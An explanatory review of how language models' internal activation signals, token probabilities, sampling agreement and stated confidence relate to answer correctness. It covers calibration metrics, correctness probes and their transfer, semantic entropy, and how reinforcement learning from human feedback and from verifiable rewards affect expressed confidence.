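# Internal uncertainty signals and expressed confidence in language models after reinforcement learning

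## What is being compared, and how is the gap measured?

Suppose a user asks a large language model for the year a treaty came into force and the probability that its answer is correct. The model gives the wrong year and adds "95%". A researcher records the numbers inside the network as it produces that answer, then passes them to a small classifier fitted earlier on thousands of other answers, some right and some wrong. The classifier estimates a 30% chance that the answer is correct. The two figures would lead a reader to opposite decisions about trusting the same answer. The subject here is how far apart such figures generally are, and whether a now common kind of training, which rewards a model only for a correct final answer, widens the gap.

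The treaty example is invented, but the pattern it shows is common. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Yet classifiers applied to the same models' internals separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. All of these models are small, so the rates may not hold for the largest systems.

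### Three sources of confidence

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers; the 8-billion-parameter forecasting model studied in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) has 36. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state. Internal numbers like these are called activations. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one token and repeats the process.

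A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. Researchers train the probe without changing the model.

A confidence figure can therefore come from three places. The activation signal is the information about correctness or uncertainty that a probe or similar tool can read from hidden states. Output-distribution confidence comes from the model's probabilities over text. It is high when the answer's tokens had high probability, or when repeated sampling keeps returning the same answer. Semantic entropy, a popular version of the sampling approach, groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized" confidence, is the number or phrase that the model writes about its own answer, generated token by token like the rest of its output.

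The field's terminology blurs the first two. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) and *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) both use "internal confidence" for token probabilities, and the second paper averages them across the answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the token probabilities instead, and describes them as internal generation statistics. For a ten-token answer in which every token had probability 0.95, the average is 0.95 and the product is about 0.60.

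Whatever the formula, a token probability measures how likely the model was to write those particular words. It depends partly on wording, since "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" compete for the same probability, and its calculation doesn't take into account whether the answer is true. A probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and it can use information in middle layers that may never affect the next-token probabilities. Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities therefore tests whether two features of the model's output agree, while comparing it with a probe tests whether the activations contain information about correctness that the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

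Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, also use "internal" for the output distribution, but they strictly separate agreement between two confidence measures from agreement with the facts. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability on individual questions was only 0.135. In one exception, a task that asks for humorous misspellings of names, the two measures moved together while accuracy was fairly low, so confidence measures can agree and still be a poor guide to whether answers are correct.

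Stated confidence and token probabilities also seem to be partly separate products of the same activations. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that probes on the activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a token-based confidence measure, and that the two predictions were largely independent. The same activations were only about as good as the token-based measure at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Activations may contain more information about how confident a model will appear than about whether it is correct, so a probe has to be judged by the label it was trained on. For example, the probe of Ghosh and colleagues predicts whether sampled answers will disagree, not whether they are correct.

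### Base models, human preferences and checked answers

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a base model and a model with further training continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name but then continued with text about governors, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences. Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and then one or both of two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward makes the better ones more likely.

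In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. The score is a proxy for human approval, and it can depend on anything in the text, including tone.

Outcome-reward reinforcement learning rewards an attempt only if its final result is correct, regardless of its tone. When a program does the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and co-workers coined in autumn 2024. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. For coding tasks, the check is often a set of tests that the code must pass. A common RLVR algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same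 prompt.

The difference matters for confidence because an RLHF reward can favour confident wording directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that average reward model scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added emphasis, and −1.86 for hedged statements. The human raters in the underlying data did not favour emphasis, but they too marked down hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on responses that included confidence scores, and all of the models tended to favour responses with high scores.

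A pure correctness check gives the same reward for "77, certainly" as for "77, but this is a guess", and it gives no reward for a wrong answer, even a hedged one. If RLVR changes stated confidence, it must therefore do so indirectly. Released reasoning models that get large amounts of RLVR usually get a good deal of RLHF as well, so their overconfidence is weak evidence about either method on its own. Comparing the same model before and after a single stage of training is more informative.

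### Measuring confidence against correctness

Let answer $i$ carry a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A source of confidence is calibrated when its figures match frequencies, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

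No finite set of answers can establish this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

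$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

For both of these, lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures something else, namely whether correct answers get higher figures than wrong ones. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences $p^+$ and $p^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^+ = p^-).$$

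A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and states 95% confidence in each. All the answers fall into a single bin with accuracy 0.60 and confidence 0.95, so the ECE is 0.35. Every pair of answers is tied on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or 0.3625.

A probe gives 0.9 to 50 of the answers, 45 of them correct, and 0.3 to the other 50, 15 of them correct. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 1,950/2,400, or 0.81. The Brier score is 0.15.

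Two further sets of figures for the same answers show what each metric responds to.

| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to all (the model's statement) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |
| 0.90 to one half, 0.30 to the other (the probe) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 to all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 to the half where the probe gives 0.90, 0.80 to the rest | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.279 |

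If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its statements are useless for deciding which answers to check. If it instead stated 99% for the answers the probe scores higher and 80% for the rest, it would be badly overconfident but would still rank the answers exactly as well as the probe does.

### The ranking gap and the level gap

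These cases need two separate measures. The ranking gap is the AUROC of the activation signal minus the AUROC of stated confidence, which is 0.31 in the example. The level gap is the difference between their expected calibration errors (ECE), which is 0.35.

A level gap may mean only that the stated confidence is on the wrong scale, and rescaling can often remove it. Guo and colleagues review several rescaling methods, all fitted on held-out labelled answers. Temperature scaling adjusts one parameter, Platt scaling adjusts two, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function. Any such map that takes 99% to 90% and 80% to 30% would correct the last row of the table. No such map can correct the first row, because the stated confidence there is constant and would still be constant after rescaling. As Sarfati and colleagues note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a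 rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. A ranking gap means that the stated confidence lacks information that the activations have.

The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, which is how well the confidence values separate likely from unlikely successes. Ghosh and colleagues separate the two in language models using an old decomposition from weather forecasting. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus resolution, plus a constant set by overall accuracy. In the example, the constant is 0.24. The model's stated confidence has a penalty of 0.1225 and zero resolution, whereas the probe has no penalty and a resolution of 0.09.

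Both kinds of gap occur in practice. The forecasting model in the study by Sarfati and colleagues had a level gap but almost no ranking gap. AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability, while ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model from Zhipu AI, had both gaps on the same kind of forecasting question, with AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691 and ECE of 0.102 against 0.255. For the smaller related model GLM-4.7-Flash, the ranking gap looked just as large at first, with AUROC of 0.768 against 0.669. It shrank to 0.055, with an interval that includes zero, once the researchers excluded attempts whose written reasoning had already revealed the answer to the probe.

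Level gaps need particular caution because the probes on the two GLM models were trained on 11,835 labelled attempts at questions of the same type, while the models stated their confidence without that data. Part of any raw difference in ECE therefore comes from the labels, and a fair test would rescale the stated figures on the same data. ECE also depends on the number of bins. On one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.050 for their probe with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. On the same questions, rescaled stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three sources but only about half the resolution of agreement among samples, because the rescaled values were close to the average accuracy, much like those of the model that always states 60%.

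Training can lower ECE by raising accuracy, even if the model's stated confidence doesn't change. If the model in the example learned to answer 80 questions correctly and still stated 95%, its ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0.15. Ma and colleagues warn of this effect, and their own results appear to include a case of it. After GRPO training of Qwen3-8B, the average ECE of stated confidence on five mathematics benchmarks improved from 0.435 to 0.372, but its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which is little better than guessing at which answers are wrong.

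The gap between the activation signal and stated confidence can widen in three ways. Suppose that before training, a model's probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.65. Training might raise the probe's AUROC to 0.85 and leave that of stated confidence unchanged, so the activations become more informative but the statements don't. It might instead leave the probe's AUROC at 0.75 and lower that of stated confidence to 0.55, so the statements give users less information than before. Or it might do both. The first two changes both produce a ranking gap of 0.20, so a study has to report both AUROCs before and after training to distinguish them. Even then, the comparison is not exact, because training changes which answers are wrong. If it removes the easy mistakes first, the remaining ones may be harder for any signal to detect.

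## Do activations show whether an answer is correct?

A ranking gap means little unless the probe used to measure it is sound. A simple probe usually separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on questions like those in its training data, with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, but it may do no better than guessing on unfamiliar kinds of question. Both results depend on how researchers build the probe.

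### Building a correctness probe

The usual recipe has five steps.

1. Collect hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and have the model answer each one.
2. Grade each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, or ask a second model to do so. A correct answer gets the label 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. Save the hidden state at one chosen layer and one chosen token, which turns each answer into a list of a few thousand numbers.
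4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those numbers.
5. Run the fitted probe on questions it has not seen, and compute its AUROC.

The logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ that give high probabilities to the correct training answers and low ones to the rest. When a probe has more weights than training answers, it can fit chance patterns in the training set, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

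*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this method to 444 programming tasks. For each task, the probe uses a hidden state of 2,560 numbers from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. Over 50 random splits into training and test tasks, the probe achieved an average AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether the code would pass its tests.

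Researchers rarely know in advance which layer and token position to probe, so they try many. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for every layer at several token positions, chose the best one on a validation set, and used the test set only once. If they had chosen the probe on the test set, some layers would have looked good by luck.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler probe that needs no fitting procedure. It averages the hidden states for correctly answered questions and, separately, for the others. The difference between the two averages, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is its position along that direction. About 160 labelled questions gave decent results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set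 of 48,540.

### P(True), P(IK) and truth directions

Modern work on this question starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The paper defined two quantities that measure different things, although later papers often mention them together.

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to one of its own answers being correct. The researchers sampled an answer, put it back into a prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked the model whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They measured P(True) as the probability of the token for (A), so it is a form of output-distribution confidence and involves no probe. It usually stayed near 50% and was badly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Adding other sampled answers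 for comparison helped further on short questions, though less on code and long mathematical solutions. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. To train the model to estimate this, the researchers sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". An extra output attached to the model learned to predict these labels from the question's last token. On unseen questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864.

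The researchers also adjusted the whole model while training P(IK), unlike a probe, which is trained on frozen activations. The result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, and some of that information may not have been in the activations before training. Still, P(IK) depended on more than the wording of the question. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer, although training had used only questions without such articles.

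Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training text on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only model B did. Model B's average was higher by a similar amount on the questions that only it answered correctly. P(IK) therefore has a model-specific part, but that part is small compared with what the two models share.

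In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states of an unmodified language model as it read true and false statements on topics such as cities and chemical elements. On a topic missing from its training data, the classifier labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the language model. The statements came from the researchers' dataset, so the study tested whether a classifier can detect truth in text that the model reads, which is related to but separate from detecting whether the model's own answer is correct.

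Collin Burns and co-workers removed the labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ ending in "yes" and $x^-$ ending in "no". If a probe tracks truth, its probabilities for the two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method looks for a probe that minimises

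$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. But properties other than truth can satisfy the same two conditions, so this accuracy doesn't establish which property the probes detect.

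### Layer, token and pooling

In the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, probes trained on early layers performed poorly. Performance levelled off about halfway through the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. This makes sense if a model needs several layers to represent what a question is about before its activations can reflect how well it will answer.

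The choice of token can matter more. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets at any length, then compared probes at different token positions. They use "exact answer" for the part of a response that states the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The signal of correctness was strong just after the question, faded as the model began to write, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again towards the end of the response, but not as high.

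| Position of the hidden state | Mistral-7B: trivia | Mistral-7B: pronouns | Mistral-7B: maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Llama-3-8B: pronouns | Llama-3-8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

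The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions of two of the models. "Pronouns" is Winobias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to. For Mistral on mathematics, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC by 0.18. This increase is about twice the ranking gap for GLM-4.5-Air in the previous section, so a badly placed probe could hide a real gap between activations and stated confidence.

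Pooling means combining the hidden states of several tokens, usually by averaging them. With pooling, researchers don't have to find the answer inside the response, a step for which Orgad and colleagues needed a second model. But averaging dilutes a localised signal. If two tokens in a 40-token response hold most of the information, they make up only 5% of the average. Averaging dilutes token scores too. On trivia, averaging Mistral's raw token scores over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.60, while taking the lowest score within the exact answer gave 0.75.

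### Right answers that the model seldom gives

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to pick the one with the highest score. For Mistral's chat version, this gave 70% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 57% for picking the most frequent answer and 55% for the answer the model gives without random sampling. The gain on trivia was smaller, with 71% for the probe and 67% for the most frequent answer.

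One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The probe picked Blaenavon. On trivia questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe found the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random pick.

The researchers conclude that a model may encode the correct answer yet consistently generate a wrong one, but their experiment directly shows something somewhat narrower. The probe compares hidden states recorded after the model has written each of the 30 candidate answers. It shows that the activations respond differently to "Blaenavon" after the model has written it. It doesn't show that "Blaenavon" can be read from the activations while the model is writing "Caerleon".

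Choosing answers with the probe can also lower accuracy. On trivia questions that Mistral usually but not always answered correctly, its most frequent answer was correct 99% of the time, compared with 89% for the probe's choice. For the base version of Mistral, choosing with the probe did not improve overall accuracy on trivia.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers a model would give if asked the same question 30 times. On trivia, the probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong one. Activations therefore seem to be a better guide to a model's indecision than to its repeated errors, which are the errors a user is least likely to notice.

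### Before and after the answer

A probe on the question's last token and a probe on the answer both predict correctness. Before the answer, the hidden state can only reflect whether the model is able to answer correctly, while afterwards it can also reflect whether this particular answer is right. A probe on the Welsh question alone gives all 30 samples the same score, so it can't rank Blaenavon above Caerleon.

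A probe that reads activations before the model answers has limited accuracy when answers are sampled at random. If a model answered every question correctly in exactly half of its attempts, no score computed from the question could predict which attempts would succeed, and the best possible AUROC would be 0.5. This limit disappears when the model always picks its most likely token, because the question then determines the answer, but the probe must still anticipate an answer that the model hasn't computed yet.

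Even so, early probes do fairly well on factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83 on TriviaQA for all six models. When asked for a percentage chance of answering each question correctly, the models gave estimates with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64. Some models replied "I don't know" without being invited to, and these questions clustered at the low end of the probe's scale. The researchers took this as a sign that the probe's direction captures confidence as well as correctness. But they had labelled such replies as wrong when training the probe, which would push those questions towards the low end anyway. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, left refusals out.

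Long reasoning weakens the signal present before the model starts writing. Lugoloobi and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three reasoning-effort settings, at that point. From the lowest setting to the highest, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. This explanation is uncertain, because the neural network did much worse than the linear probe in a related test that predicted the share of successful attempts. Alternatively, the outcome may depend more on the reasoning itself, which happens after the probe's measurement.

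The same study found that probes trained on activations predicted how hard a problem is for people better than how likely the model was to solve it. On competition problems whose difficulty ratings came from student results, the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with those ratings. For the models' own success rates, the correlations were 0.40 to 0.64.

### Probing a chain of reasoning

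A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers before it replies, as it checks its work and tries other methods. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's activations at these points show that it already has the right answer.

The researchers split each reasoning text into paragraphs and started a new segment wherever a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively" suggested a change in the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer from each segment and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers merged segments without an answer into a neighbour that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the segment's final token. They tried linear probes and small neural networks, and the linear probes performed better in many cases.

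Five of the models were distilled versions of Llama and Qwen, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). Each training set used at most 1,000 questions, but these yielded thousands of labelled segments.

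For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Larger models generally gave better results. The distilled Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 25 usable problems and 104 segments for this model.

Calibration was also mostly good. ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across all models and datasets, and most values were below 0.1. For QwQ-32B, the only model in the group trained with reinforcement learning, ECE was 0.03 on GSM8K, but the probe was little help in finding mistakes because it predicted that almost every answer was correct. Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, was 0.49, compared with about 0.45 for predicting that every answer is correct.

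Probes on newer models get similar scores. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a study in which a student model questions a teacher, probes predicted whether the student's final answer would be correct with Brier scores of 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. The larger model's better score may partly reflect higher accuracy. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a constant forecast of 85% has a Brier score of 0.128.

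Zhang and colleagues also probed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at earlier points within a segment on MATH. Probe accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the segment. It was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the answer. Some of this early signal may come from previous segments, since the model is often rechecking a result it has already written down.

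In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether the signal is useful in practice. They gave the same model MATH problems and cut off its reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose probe score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. At 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%, a drop of about two problems in 500. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used a similar number of tokens.

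The authors conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. The saving shows that the model often keeps writing after its activations indicate a correct answer, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because five of the six models learned to reason by imitation. A probe on ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH than one on the distilled model, which suggests that imitating long reasoning strengthens the signal.

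### Do probes work on new kinds of question?

A probe that detects a general marker of correctness should work on datasets not used in its training. Results are mixed, even within single studies.

| Study and model | Trained on | AUROC there | Tested on | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, 52B | TriviaQA | 0.86 | Arithmetic | 0.93 |
| Same | TriviaQA | 0.86 | Last word of a passage | 0.61 |
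| Same | TriviaQA | 0.86 | GSM8K | 0.62 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | 0.83 | Which country a city is in | 0.88 |
| Same | TriviaQA | 0.83 | GSM8K | 0.50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, distilled Llama-8B | MATH | 0.84 | GSM8K | 0.83 |
| Same | MATH | 0.84 | KnowLogic | 0.63 |

Even a probe trained on KnowLogic itself reached only 0.67, so the low score in the last row is only a small failure of transfer. The zero transfer from trivia to GSM8K is more informative, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got decent results when they trained on GSM8K. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but it lay in a different direction from the one for trivia. The directions for several of their smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to each other. More varied training data helps somewhat. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, passages and code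 to the trivia questions, the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.62 to 0.75 without any GSM8K training questions.

A probe can be poorly calibrated on a new dataset even when it still ranks answers well. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on KnowLogic that ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUROC 0.81 and 0.80), but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. Rescaling its outputs using some labelled AIME answers might fix this.

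Orgad and colleagues are more sceptical about transfer. Most of their probes scored above 0.5 on new datasets, but rarely did better than the model's own token scores, which need no training. The method also favoured the probes, because they chose the layer and token on the target dataset and counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success. Probes clearly beat the token scores only when the datasets called for similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

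Work from 2026 is mostly consistent with this. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes transferred well in both directions between two mathematical datasets, GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for three models against a baseline of always guessing the more common label. On average, the Llama probe beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 points on others. The Gemma and Qwen probes beat it on their own datasets but fell below it on others. Transfer therefore depends on the model as well as the subject.

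*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests probes for a related property, whether a question can be answered at all, in six recent models. The probes scored 0.77 to 0.97 when transferred between two mathematical datasets. They scored 0.66 to 0.94, depending on the model and layer, when transferred between mathematics and questions about a passage. Four of the six models met a criterion, set before the first transfer test, for having separate signals for different kinds of question. All six met it when the layer was chosen without labels from the target dataset. Using those labels to choose the layer can therefore make a probe look more general than it is.

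When a probe transfers poorly to a new kind of question, the ranking gap can reverse. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia beat stated confidence by 0.25 on trivia questions. On GSM8K, the same probe was at chance while stated confidence reached 0.60, a gap of −0.10. A probe trained on the wrong kind of question measures only part of what the activations hold, so the negative gap doesn't mean that the model's statements contained more information than its activations.

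## What does disagreement among sampled answers reveal?

A correctness probe needs hundreds of graded answers and often fails on kinds of question missing from its training data. A researcher can avoid grading by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Agreement is a form of output-distribution confidence, but it is closely linked to the activations, because a probe can predict from a single hidden state how much the answers would disagree.

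### One meaning, many wordings

The standard measure of spread is entropy. If the possible answers $s$ have probabilities $p(s)$, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\,\ln p(s).$$

The entropy of the answers is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Entropy can overstate a model's uncertainty about an answer when each wording counts as a separate answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although 90% of the probability now supports Paris. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing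 the entropy gives 0.33.

Length causes a second distortion. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers look more uncertain than short ones. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, which assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Kuhn and colleagues found that the correction made a large difference on one dataset and none on another.

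### The semantic entropy algorithm

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by measuring spread over meanings.

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at a temperature of about 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a low setting favours the most likely tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model judges whether one answer implies another. An answer joins an existing group if it and the group's first member imply each other, and otherwise it starts a new group.
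3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals, $H = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$.

The implication has to hold in both directions because a more specific answer implies a vaguer one but not the reverse. The judging model also sees the question, since "Paris" implies nothing without it. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand, their judging model was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases and 95.5% of the cases from CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text.

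Step 3 needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't reveal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a discrete version that uses each group's share of the samples instead. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

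Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with ten different meanings give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Some papers divide by this maximum, which turns 0.90 into 0.39. The 2023 paper used a different estimate, the unweighted average of $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups, which would be 1.34 for the same shares. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be applied to another without checking the formula.

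The entropy is a score for the question as a whole, not for any single answer. If ten sampled answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90 whether the correct answer is in the largest group or appeared only once. To test the method, researchers generate one more answer to each question at low temperature, grade it, and check whether these answers are wrong more often when entropy is high.

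### From trivia questions to Nature

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than P(True), word overlap between the samples, and ordinary entropy with or without the length correction. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so on short factual answers the entropy formula adds fairly little beyond grouping the samples by meaning.

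A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because less random sampling misses alternative answers and more random sampling produces mistakes that the model would otherwise rarely make.

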